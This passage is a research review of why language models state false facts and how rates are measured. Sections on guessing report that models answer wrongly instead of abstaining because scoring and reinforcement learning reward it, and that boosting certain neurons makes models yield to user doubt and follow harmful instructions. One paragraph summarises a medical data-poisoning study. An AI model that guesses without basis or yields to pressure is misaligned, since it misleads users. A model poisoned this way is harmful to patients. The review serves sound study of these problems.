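It seems better to add the missing documents during pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the model's developers looked for web pages that would answer the questions in a factual benchmark and checked whether their corpus already contained them. Adding such pages in training experiments improved the scores. This is evidence that gaps in the corpus cause factual errors in a recent model, but the developers picked the pages to fit the test, so any gap the benchmark didn't cover would have remained. They also found that a smaller model with a search engine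 did much better on short factual questions than a larger one without, and they rely on search for rare facts and recent information.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Whether a model gets a fact right depends both on how many documents cover it and on competition from similar facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named this competition effect "knowledge overshadowing". In one of their examples, a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea and the model answers Kim Jong Un. North Korea and Kim appear together so often in the corpus that the word "singer" has too little influence on the answer.

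A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), measured the effect in models trained from scratch. Suppose a corpus contains "Happy New Year" 100 times and "Happy Groundhog Day" once. A model showing the effect completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Both phrases in the corpus are correct, but the model combines them into a wrong one. The experiments used random tokens instead of English phrases so that the researchers could control every repetition.

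They varied P, the ratio between the number of examples of the common fact and of the rare one, from 2 to 100. To measure the errors, they took how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt and divided it by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. This relative error rate, R, followed

R(P) = α · log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The law can't hold for all ratios, since an error rate cannot grow forever, but it fitted well over this range.

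Errors also increased when the two prompts shared more of their wording. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a politician. A longer prompt that differed only in that word would produce more errors.

Surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more effectively and so merge rare patterns into common ones. In the OLMo 2 comparison, however, larger models did better on entities that appear only once. Both results can be right, because the OLMo 2 comparison covers errors of every kind, while Zhang and colleagues' result covers only cases where a nearly identical prompt has a much more common answer. A larger model may know more rare facts overall and still be more likely to go wrong in those cases.

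The law implies that adding documents to a corpus can make a model worse at some questions. For example, adding a thousand articles about a famous person may make the model less accurate about a little-known person with a similar name and job. In a similar case from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, but the model gives a much higher probability to Elon Musk.

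*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes another case, in which a model answered a question about the computer scientist Sarita Adve with the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The paper scores how strongly two terms are associated on a scale from 0 to 1. "Computer scientist" scores 0.0785 with the wrong organization and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name scores only 0.0006 with the wrong one, so the model seems to have answered as if the question were about a typical computer scientist, though a single case can't confirm this.

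*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) tests which words in a prompt trigger a false answer by putting pieces of the prompt into many other random sentences and recording how often the same false answer returns. For OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, the researchers found the same associations in that text. The tests show that certain words trigger the error, but the link to the corpus is still a correlation because nobody retrained the model without the documents containing those associations.

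Zhang and colleagues also reduced these errors without changing the corpus. Their method hides parts of the prompt in turn to find which words have too little influence on the answer, then increases the influence of those words. This improved factual accuracy by 27.9% on their own test for overshadowing, and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two other tests.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

If a corpus repeats a falsehood often enough, a model learns it as well as any true fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if they were better at predicting what people write. The study did not change any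 training text, so this evidence is correlational. The test is also less informative about newer models, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and are probably in many training corpora.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested whether false training text causes models to make errors. They replaced 0.001% of the training text with false medical statements, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Even that small a fraction of a corpus can make up much of its text about one treatment. The damaged models matched undamaged ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would not have noticed the damage. Checking the models' output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

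A document can also be true when someone writes it and false by the time a model learns from it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that connects a company with its chief executive from a previous decade. The review includes no measurements, but the work on overshadowing suggests why this could happen. If someone ran a company for ten years and a successor took over two months ago, nearly all the documents name the wrong person. Deleting old documents would help with questions about the current chief executive but would also remove correct information about the past.

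The same review describes a fault in training data that could cause errors even when the model has a document to work from. Developers often train models to summarize using examples that people wrote, and some of those summaries contain details that are not in the original text. A model trained on them learns to add such details.

### Useless text and filtering

Junk text in the training corpus can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores, even if the junk isn't false, and the effect is largest for rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies in their training data with junk, so that only one token in eight carried useful knowledge. When each useful fact had 100 exposures, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. The reduction was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000.

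They also found that putting the same marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. Without being told what the marker meant, the model learned from the text to prioritize memorizing the marked passages. On the real web, the name of the source, such as wikipedia.org, could serve the same purpose. The experiment shows a causal effect, but junk text on the real web is more varied than the junk they used.

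Removing the junk should help for the same reason, but a strict filter may remove the only page that mentions a fact. Gu and colleagues looked in the educational web pages used to train nanochat for answers to questions from Google searches, and found none for about 34% of the questions. They checked only the 100 best matches for each question, and some answers may never have been on the pages the filter examined, so it is unclear how many of these gaps the filter caused. Even so, educational text alone is probably a poor training set for a model that needs to know about obscure companies.

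### Text written by models

Model-written text now makes up a large part of some corpora and can pass earlier models' mistakes on to new models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. The rarest content disappeared first, as one would expect if models mostly write about common things. This loss would leave later models with even fewer documents about rare facts. The experiment shows that training on model output causes the loss, but it is an extreme case, since developers normally mix synthetic text with human writing.

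Synthetic text can also help. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes experiments in which OLMo-2 7B trained on textbooks, blog posts and question-and-answer pages written by various other models. OLMo-2 could generally answer more factual questions afterwards when there was more text, with a correlation of 0.68 across 11 sets of texts. All the runs used the same number of training tokens, so more text presumably meant less repetition of the same sentences. Neither the size of the model that wrote the text nor its knowledge of the subject predicted how many questions OLMo-2 could answer.

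These results do not show that errors in synthetic text are harmless, because the researchers measured how much the author models knew beforehand and did not vary the number of false statements in the texts. A model that knows little about a subject may still write accurately if it has a good source. With only 11 sets, the correlation is also uncertain.

### Discovery and the training data

Most of these results suggest fixing the problem of rare facts by adding documents or repeating existing ones, but in science this may also lead to fewer discoveries. In chemistry experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, more one-off examples led to more correct new formulas as well as more false ones. The researchers counted a formula as a discovery only if it first appeared in a materials database after the training data ended.

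One theory explains why a model's discoveries and false statements increase together. It assumes a "frontier" of plausible guesses, some true and some false, between known facts and obvious nonsense. If half of the model's guesses on this frontier are true, it produces one false statement for every discovery, and if only a fifth are true, it produces four. The training data may make some guesses more plausible than others, but it can't fully separate the true ones from the false.

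The same increase in discoveries appeared in genetics, where models had to propose a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. Giving the chemistry model more time to reason raised the number of discoveries but did not remove the advantage of one-off examples.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the second stage of the chemistry training three or five times over the same data, the number of discoveries no longer rose with the share of one-off examples. Extra passes helped when the data contained few one-offs, but a single pass was best when it contained many. Repetition also worsened the models' calibration, most of all on the data with many one-offs. Repeating facts to help a model remember them may therefore make it worse at proposing new ones.

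The researchers changed the training sets themselves, so these results show causation, but only for fine-tuning on at most 20,000 examples at a time. The models' original pretraining stayed the same, and nobody has yet shown that one-off facts in a pretraining corpus have the same effect. The benefit also depends on the subject. Genetics examples with more one-offs tended to improve chemical discovery when the model also trained on chemistry. A model trained on genetics alone made far fewer chemical discoveries, and the share of one-offs made no difference.

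## What happens inside the network when a fact is missing

Document counts help predict which facts a model will get wrong, but they don't explain why it answers instead of saying "I don't know". Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the network's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text. Some researchers record activations and test whether they predict errors. Others change the activations and check whether the answer changes, which gives much better evidence that those activations cause the error.

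A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One pattern might respond to the names of basketball players. Interpretability researchers call these patterns "features", but "signals" is less confusing because "feature" also means an input variable of a predictive model.

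### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. One test used the name Michael Batkin, about whom the model has no information. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and did not answer. The guess is what one would expect from pretraining, and post-training seems to have added something that stops it.

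The word "sport" activates signals that favor naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" signals outweighs them. The "can't answer" signals get their input from signals that respond to nearly any exchange between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Signals for unknown names also seem to be on whenever a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" group.

A question about Michael Jordan starts the same way, but his name activates signals for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

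To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the signals directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" signals in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same signals in the Jordan question sometimes made it respond with words such as "Underspecified". These results are causal evidence for the account, but strengthening the "unknown name" signals did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes had to be very large compared with the signals' normal strength. The method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The mechanism seems to be real in this model, but nobody knows what share of the model's false answers it explains.

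### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. Some signals in the middle layers were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity.

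The researchers had found these signals in the base model, but changing them also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while blocking it made the model decline far fewer than usual. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Post-training therefore seems to use a signal that pretraining had already created.

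The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, copy details from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced their attention even to known names.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that separates correct answers from wrong ones when the model does not decline to answer. The best signal in a 2-billion-parameter chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, which means it ranks a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The signal was also active on ordinary sentences about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire under investigation. The result shows only that the signal predicts errors, not that it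 causes them.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model can recognize a name without having the fact that the question asks for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to name one.

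Karpathy's name activated several of the same signals as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these signals enough, the model declined to name a paper. Apparently, recognizing the author was enough for the model to name a paper, even without information about his papers. This is a plausible cause of some invented references, which the singleton theorem explains poorly, but the evidence is a single case. If the same thing happens when a model fills in a table, it may leave the founding year blank for a company it has never come across and enter a wrong year for one whose name it recognizes.

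Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this kind of error on a larger scale, with 12,293 factual prompts in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where Obama lived for years. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", because the model had used what it learned about that person. They called the remaining errors, such as a guess about an unknown person's birthplace, "unassociated".

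Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the network. A classifier using Llama's last layer separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The activations mostly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The sorting method guaranteed part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, but Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they disrupted other parts of the network.

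Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, occur mostly with well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects and 14% about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Training the model to decline did not solve the problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but training on associated errors raised refusals of those to only 33%.

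### Answering despite a signal of ignorance

A model can also fail to act on a clear internal signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Even the smallest model's activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B consistently declined to describe 24 of 42 invented athletes, but only 7 of 42 well-known ones. Since a model of similar size can use such a signal, the difference probably comes from post-training.

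In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to examine why the signal is often too weak. Just before the first word of the response, they took the score of the most likely token that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that could begin an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Averaged over the models and question sets, the margin was lower for unanswerable questions but still favored answering 27% of them.

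The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the researchers could trace where it came from. About 5% of the components in a typical model had most of the influence. Those that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining came later and were often too weak to outweigh them.

Changing the components mostly supported this account. Making the abstaining components up to three times stronger reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not stop the model from answering some unanswerable questions, while strengthening the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions. The labels look too simple, though, because removing the "answering" components turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into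 abstentions, and made the models worse at telling answerable and unanswerable questions apart.

The finding is in some tension with Claude's default of not answering, but both could be right because they concern different models and different kinds of questions that a model can't answer. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The passage questions are the most similar to extracting records from reports, where the right entry may be "not stated". They also gave the weakest of the 30 results, an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B. The study does not cover wrong answers to questions that have an answer.

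The activations of these components held more information than the models used. A small classifier trained on them chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models. It also outperformed the models, including those with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.9 points on two new sets of questions.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that using familiarity to decide when to abstain makes a model abstain more often about little-known entities. In a table, that would mean more empty cells for obscure companies than for famous ones. The study also found that changing activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

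### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied individual neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to recognize false answers from each neuron's contribution while the model produced the answer, with a penalty that kept the number of neurons small. The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons.

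The table shows how often the classifier was right on new answers, half of them false. The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
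| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The biomedical results are encouraging because the classifiers were trained only on general trivia. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things.

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises in questions, such as that cats have feathers, dropped correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and followed harmful instructions. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The changes were smaller in larger models and not always steady. Gao and colleagues conclude that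 the neurons encode a tendency to give users what they ask for, and that false answers are one result of it.

This is direct causal evidence about compliance, but only indirect evidence about false facts. One of the tests counted a model as compliant when it followed a document that contradicts well-known facts. A model that extracts records is supposed to follow the document, so suppressing these neurons could make its tables less faithful to it. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression is not enough, because a model also has to remain helpful.

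The neurons seem to form during pretraining. The classifiers also distinguished false from correct answers in the corresponding base models without being retrained, and in most of the models post-training had changed these neurons less than others. This part of the evidence shows that the neurons can be used to predict errors in a base model, but not that they cause them.

Later work supports some of these claims and contradicts others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six areas, including law, finance, moral reasoning and flaws in computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 within an area but 0.563 across areas, so a detector that works on trivia may do little better than chance on contracts. Gao and colleagues' classifiers may have transferred better to biomedical questions because those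 were still short factual questions.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that small sets of neurons predict false answers, and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. But its method never selected the same neuron on all three question sets. When many neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier penalized for using more neurons keeps a few and drops the rest. The selected neurons are therefore better understood as samples from a larger group than as the place where hallucination happens.

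### Predicting errors from the source text

A model's activations while it reads an article can help predict whether its summary will be accurate, even though the article contains the facts it needs. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2B-IT, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters, summarize 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary for hallucination, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most). The researchers then tried to predict the scores using only the signals the article had activated in Gemma.

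The best predictions came from layer 11, a middle layer, and explained about 27% of the variation in scores for articles not used in the fitting. They correctly placed a summary above or below the median score 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Signals from layer 18, the last tested, did not predict the scores better than chance. A program could use such a prediction to flag a risky report before the model writes anything, but it would miss many bad summaries.

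In separate experiments, Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary texts and found that this made a small language model activate more signals, especially in its middle layers. They suggest that when the input is unclear, a model brings in concepts that the input does not support, and that these concepts end up in the output.

They also tested whether the signals cause the errors. In the quarter of cases with the worst summaries, they switched off the ten signals, out of 16,384, that contributed most to the predictions. The mean score, where lower is better, fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that the signals help cause the errors, but part of the drop may be regression to the mean, since some of the worst summaries would probably improve if the model rewrote them under any changed conditions. The summaries were still poor on average, and the study does not show whether the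 result holds for much larger models.

### Wrong numbers and swapped names

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for signals behind particular kinds of error in Gemma 2 9B. Of the 1,800 answers they used, half were true, a quarter had wrong numbers and a quarter had wrong entities. They calculated how much each signal directly raised the score of the wrong token compared with the right one, and kept the 100 signals with the largest effect.

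Four of these had a recognizable pattern. One was most active when the answer wrongly gave the year 1993. Another was active when a number was shifted, such as a date four years too late. A third was active when the answer confused people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison, and the last when it confused famous people more generally, such as Tolkien and Rowling. Chen and colleagues chose these four because their strongest activations came almost entirely from false answers. The four therefore show that such signals exist, but not how many errors have one.

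A classifier trained on the 100 signals had an AUROC of 0.93 on similar questions and 0.80 on a separate set of trivia questions, which means much of its accuracy carried over. Chen and colleagues call the method causal, but they only calculated each signal's direct contribution and tested the signals' predictive power. They did not switch off the "1993" signal to see whether the model would then give the correct year.

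## Why models guess rather than abstain, and how often they do so now

Base models guess because pretraining teaches them to produce likely text. Assistants still guess after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers rather than abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund.

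Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on ratings from people or other models makes a model repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that models still guess because developers choose between models and training methods by test scores, and most influential tests give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays on most tests

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has no chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never a model's best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer. The proof assumes only that some answer would earn the point.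 At least one answer must then have a probability above zero, and giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

When a test gives no credit for expressing uncertainty, a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in prominent leaderboards and found only one that gives any such credit. In that test, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some invented facts can score 5 or 6.

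Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, because a few of the guesses it had been withholding were correct.

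This example also counts a little against the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy looked worse, so companies can resist the incentive. The arithmetic of scoring is certain, but the claim that scoring is a main reason assistants still hallucinate is about how companies make decisions. That claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

Better models alone won't solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. A small model can also abstain well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

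### How large the penalty should be

An old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)·L

Abstaining still earns zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

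L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence required, t | Penalty, L | Average score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore abstain only at the penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer.

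No single value of t suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues note, an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the differences. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The same model could then guess in a pub quiz and abstain when filling in a medical table.

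### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to examine whether a developer who cares about scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the first one counted. Otherwise the response became "I don't know". They tested the method on four leading models, once with no scoring rule in the question and once with a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

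| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | The same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The published scores imply that the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14% when no rule was stated. Measured by accuracy alone, the model did worse with the check, because it lost one right answer for roughly every four wrong ones removed.

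Stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The results support using penalties more clearly than they support telling models about them. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty also helped, raising its score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. The check also improved scores slightly when models were told there was no penalty, but the researchers had changed it for that case so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. They didn't retrain any model, so the experiment shows which choices the scores would reward, but not how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer trained it on stated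 penalties.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. With suitable penalties, such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. They also note that sorting every response into right, wrong or abstention does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess", and that the comparison of the four models was not controlled, since each ran at its default settings.

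At least one widely followed ranking has moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now bases 10% of its main index on factual accuracy and 5% on how rarely a model hallucinates when it doesn't have the right answer, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do

Post-training can also cause more guessing. If a model is trained on an answer that gives a village mayor's birthday, and it never learned that birthday in pretraining, it may learn the date, but it may also learn to produce dates it has no basis for. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new facts can lower hallucination rates at first and raise them later. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and its errors on other questions increased as it learned them, so stopping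 early limited the damage.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding, that fine-tuning on human-labeled data can make a model less factual when the data contains things the model doesn't know. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, small models forgot old facts while learning about new people, which suggests a second reason for such losses.

Reinforcement learning can reward guessing in the same way a test does. If the reward is one for a right answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention, the training itself favors guessing, whereas a leaderboard only influences which model a company picks. This would likely make abstentions rarer, and Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after such training.

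Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and studies disagree on how this affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning reduces abstention. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things and found that the effect depends on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. What the developer rewarded during training probably matters more than the reasoning itself, though outsiders can rarely check this.

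More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce hallucination either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its checked claims without reasoning, 28.8% at the low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% whatever the setting. Fan and colleagues note that models at higher settings write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

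A different approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues (2025) had models give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the square of the gap between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

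p − p·(1 − q)² − (1 − p)·q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so training favors accurate confidence. The reward is then p², so training also favors the answer most likely to be right. But because p² is never negative, a model trained this way has no reason to abstain. It would still guess the stranger's birthday and state a confidence of 1/365. Stating the confidence helps only if the table records it with the answer.

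### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

Published hallucination rates use different denominators, and the choice can change the figure severalfold. When no denominator is specified, the SimpleQA results for the two small OpenAI models support three quite different comparisons.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| questions the model answered | 56.5% | 78.9% |
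| questions it did not get right | 24.8% | 96.7% |

GPT-5-mini answered few of the hard questions but got most of those wrong, so its rate among the questions it answered is high. The last row measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not get right. An excellent model can score badly on this measure. If it gets 95 questions out of 100 right and answers the other five incorrectly, its hallucination rate is 5% of all questions but 100% of those it did not get right.

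*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, mistakenly describes the hallucination rate in one test as a share of all answers. It reports a hallucination rate of 88% and an accuracy of 54%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

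### Current rates for answers from memory

The test in that article, AA-Omniscience, measures what models can recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. It calculates the hallucination rate over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially. It also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

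In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or 69% of those it did not get right (its hallucination rate). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and about 5% wrong, and gave no answer or a partial one to the rest.

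Fable 5.1 is better than Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers do no harm. But Gemini 4 Carbon is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably the case in most tables.

This definition can also raise a model's hallucination rate when the model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.1 turned one abstention in every hundred questions into a right answer, its rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer questions. With the weights in Artificial Analysis' main index, the model's total score would barely change. The net score doesn't have this problem and seems the better basis for comparing models.

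Models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy was also four points higher, so the drop didn't come from abstaining on questions that the older model could answer. These figures predate a change in October, when Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. The change lowered most models' net scores, so the earlier figures are not comparable with the results for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

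OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the first version of the launch announcement gave 4.2%, and OpenAI changed it to 2% within three hours. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI kept revising the metric afterwards. These revisions make OpenAI's rates a poor basis for estimating the errors in anyone's data. The 2% rate for Astra needn't contradict the 51% from Artificial Analysis, which asks difficult questions and leaves out the ones a model gets right.

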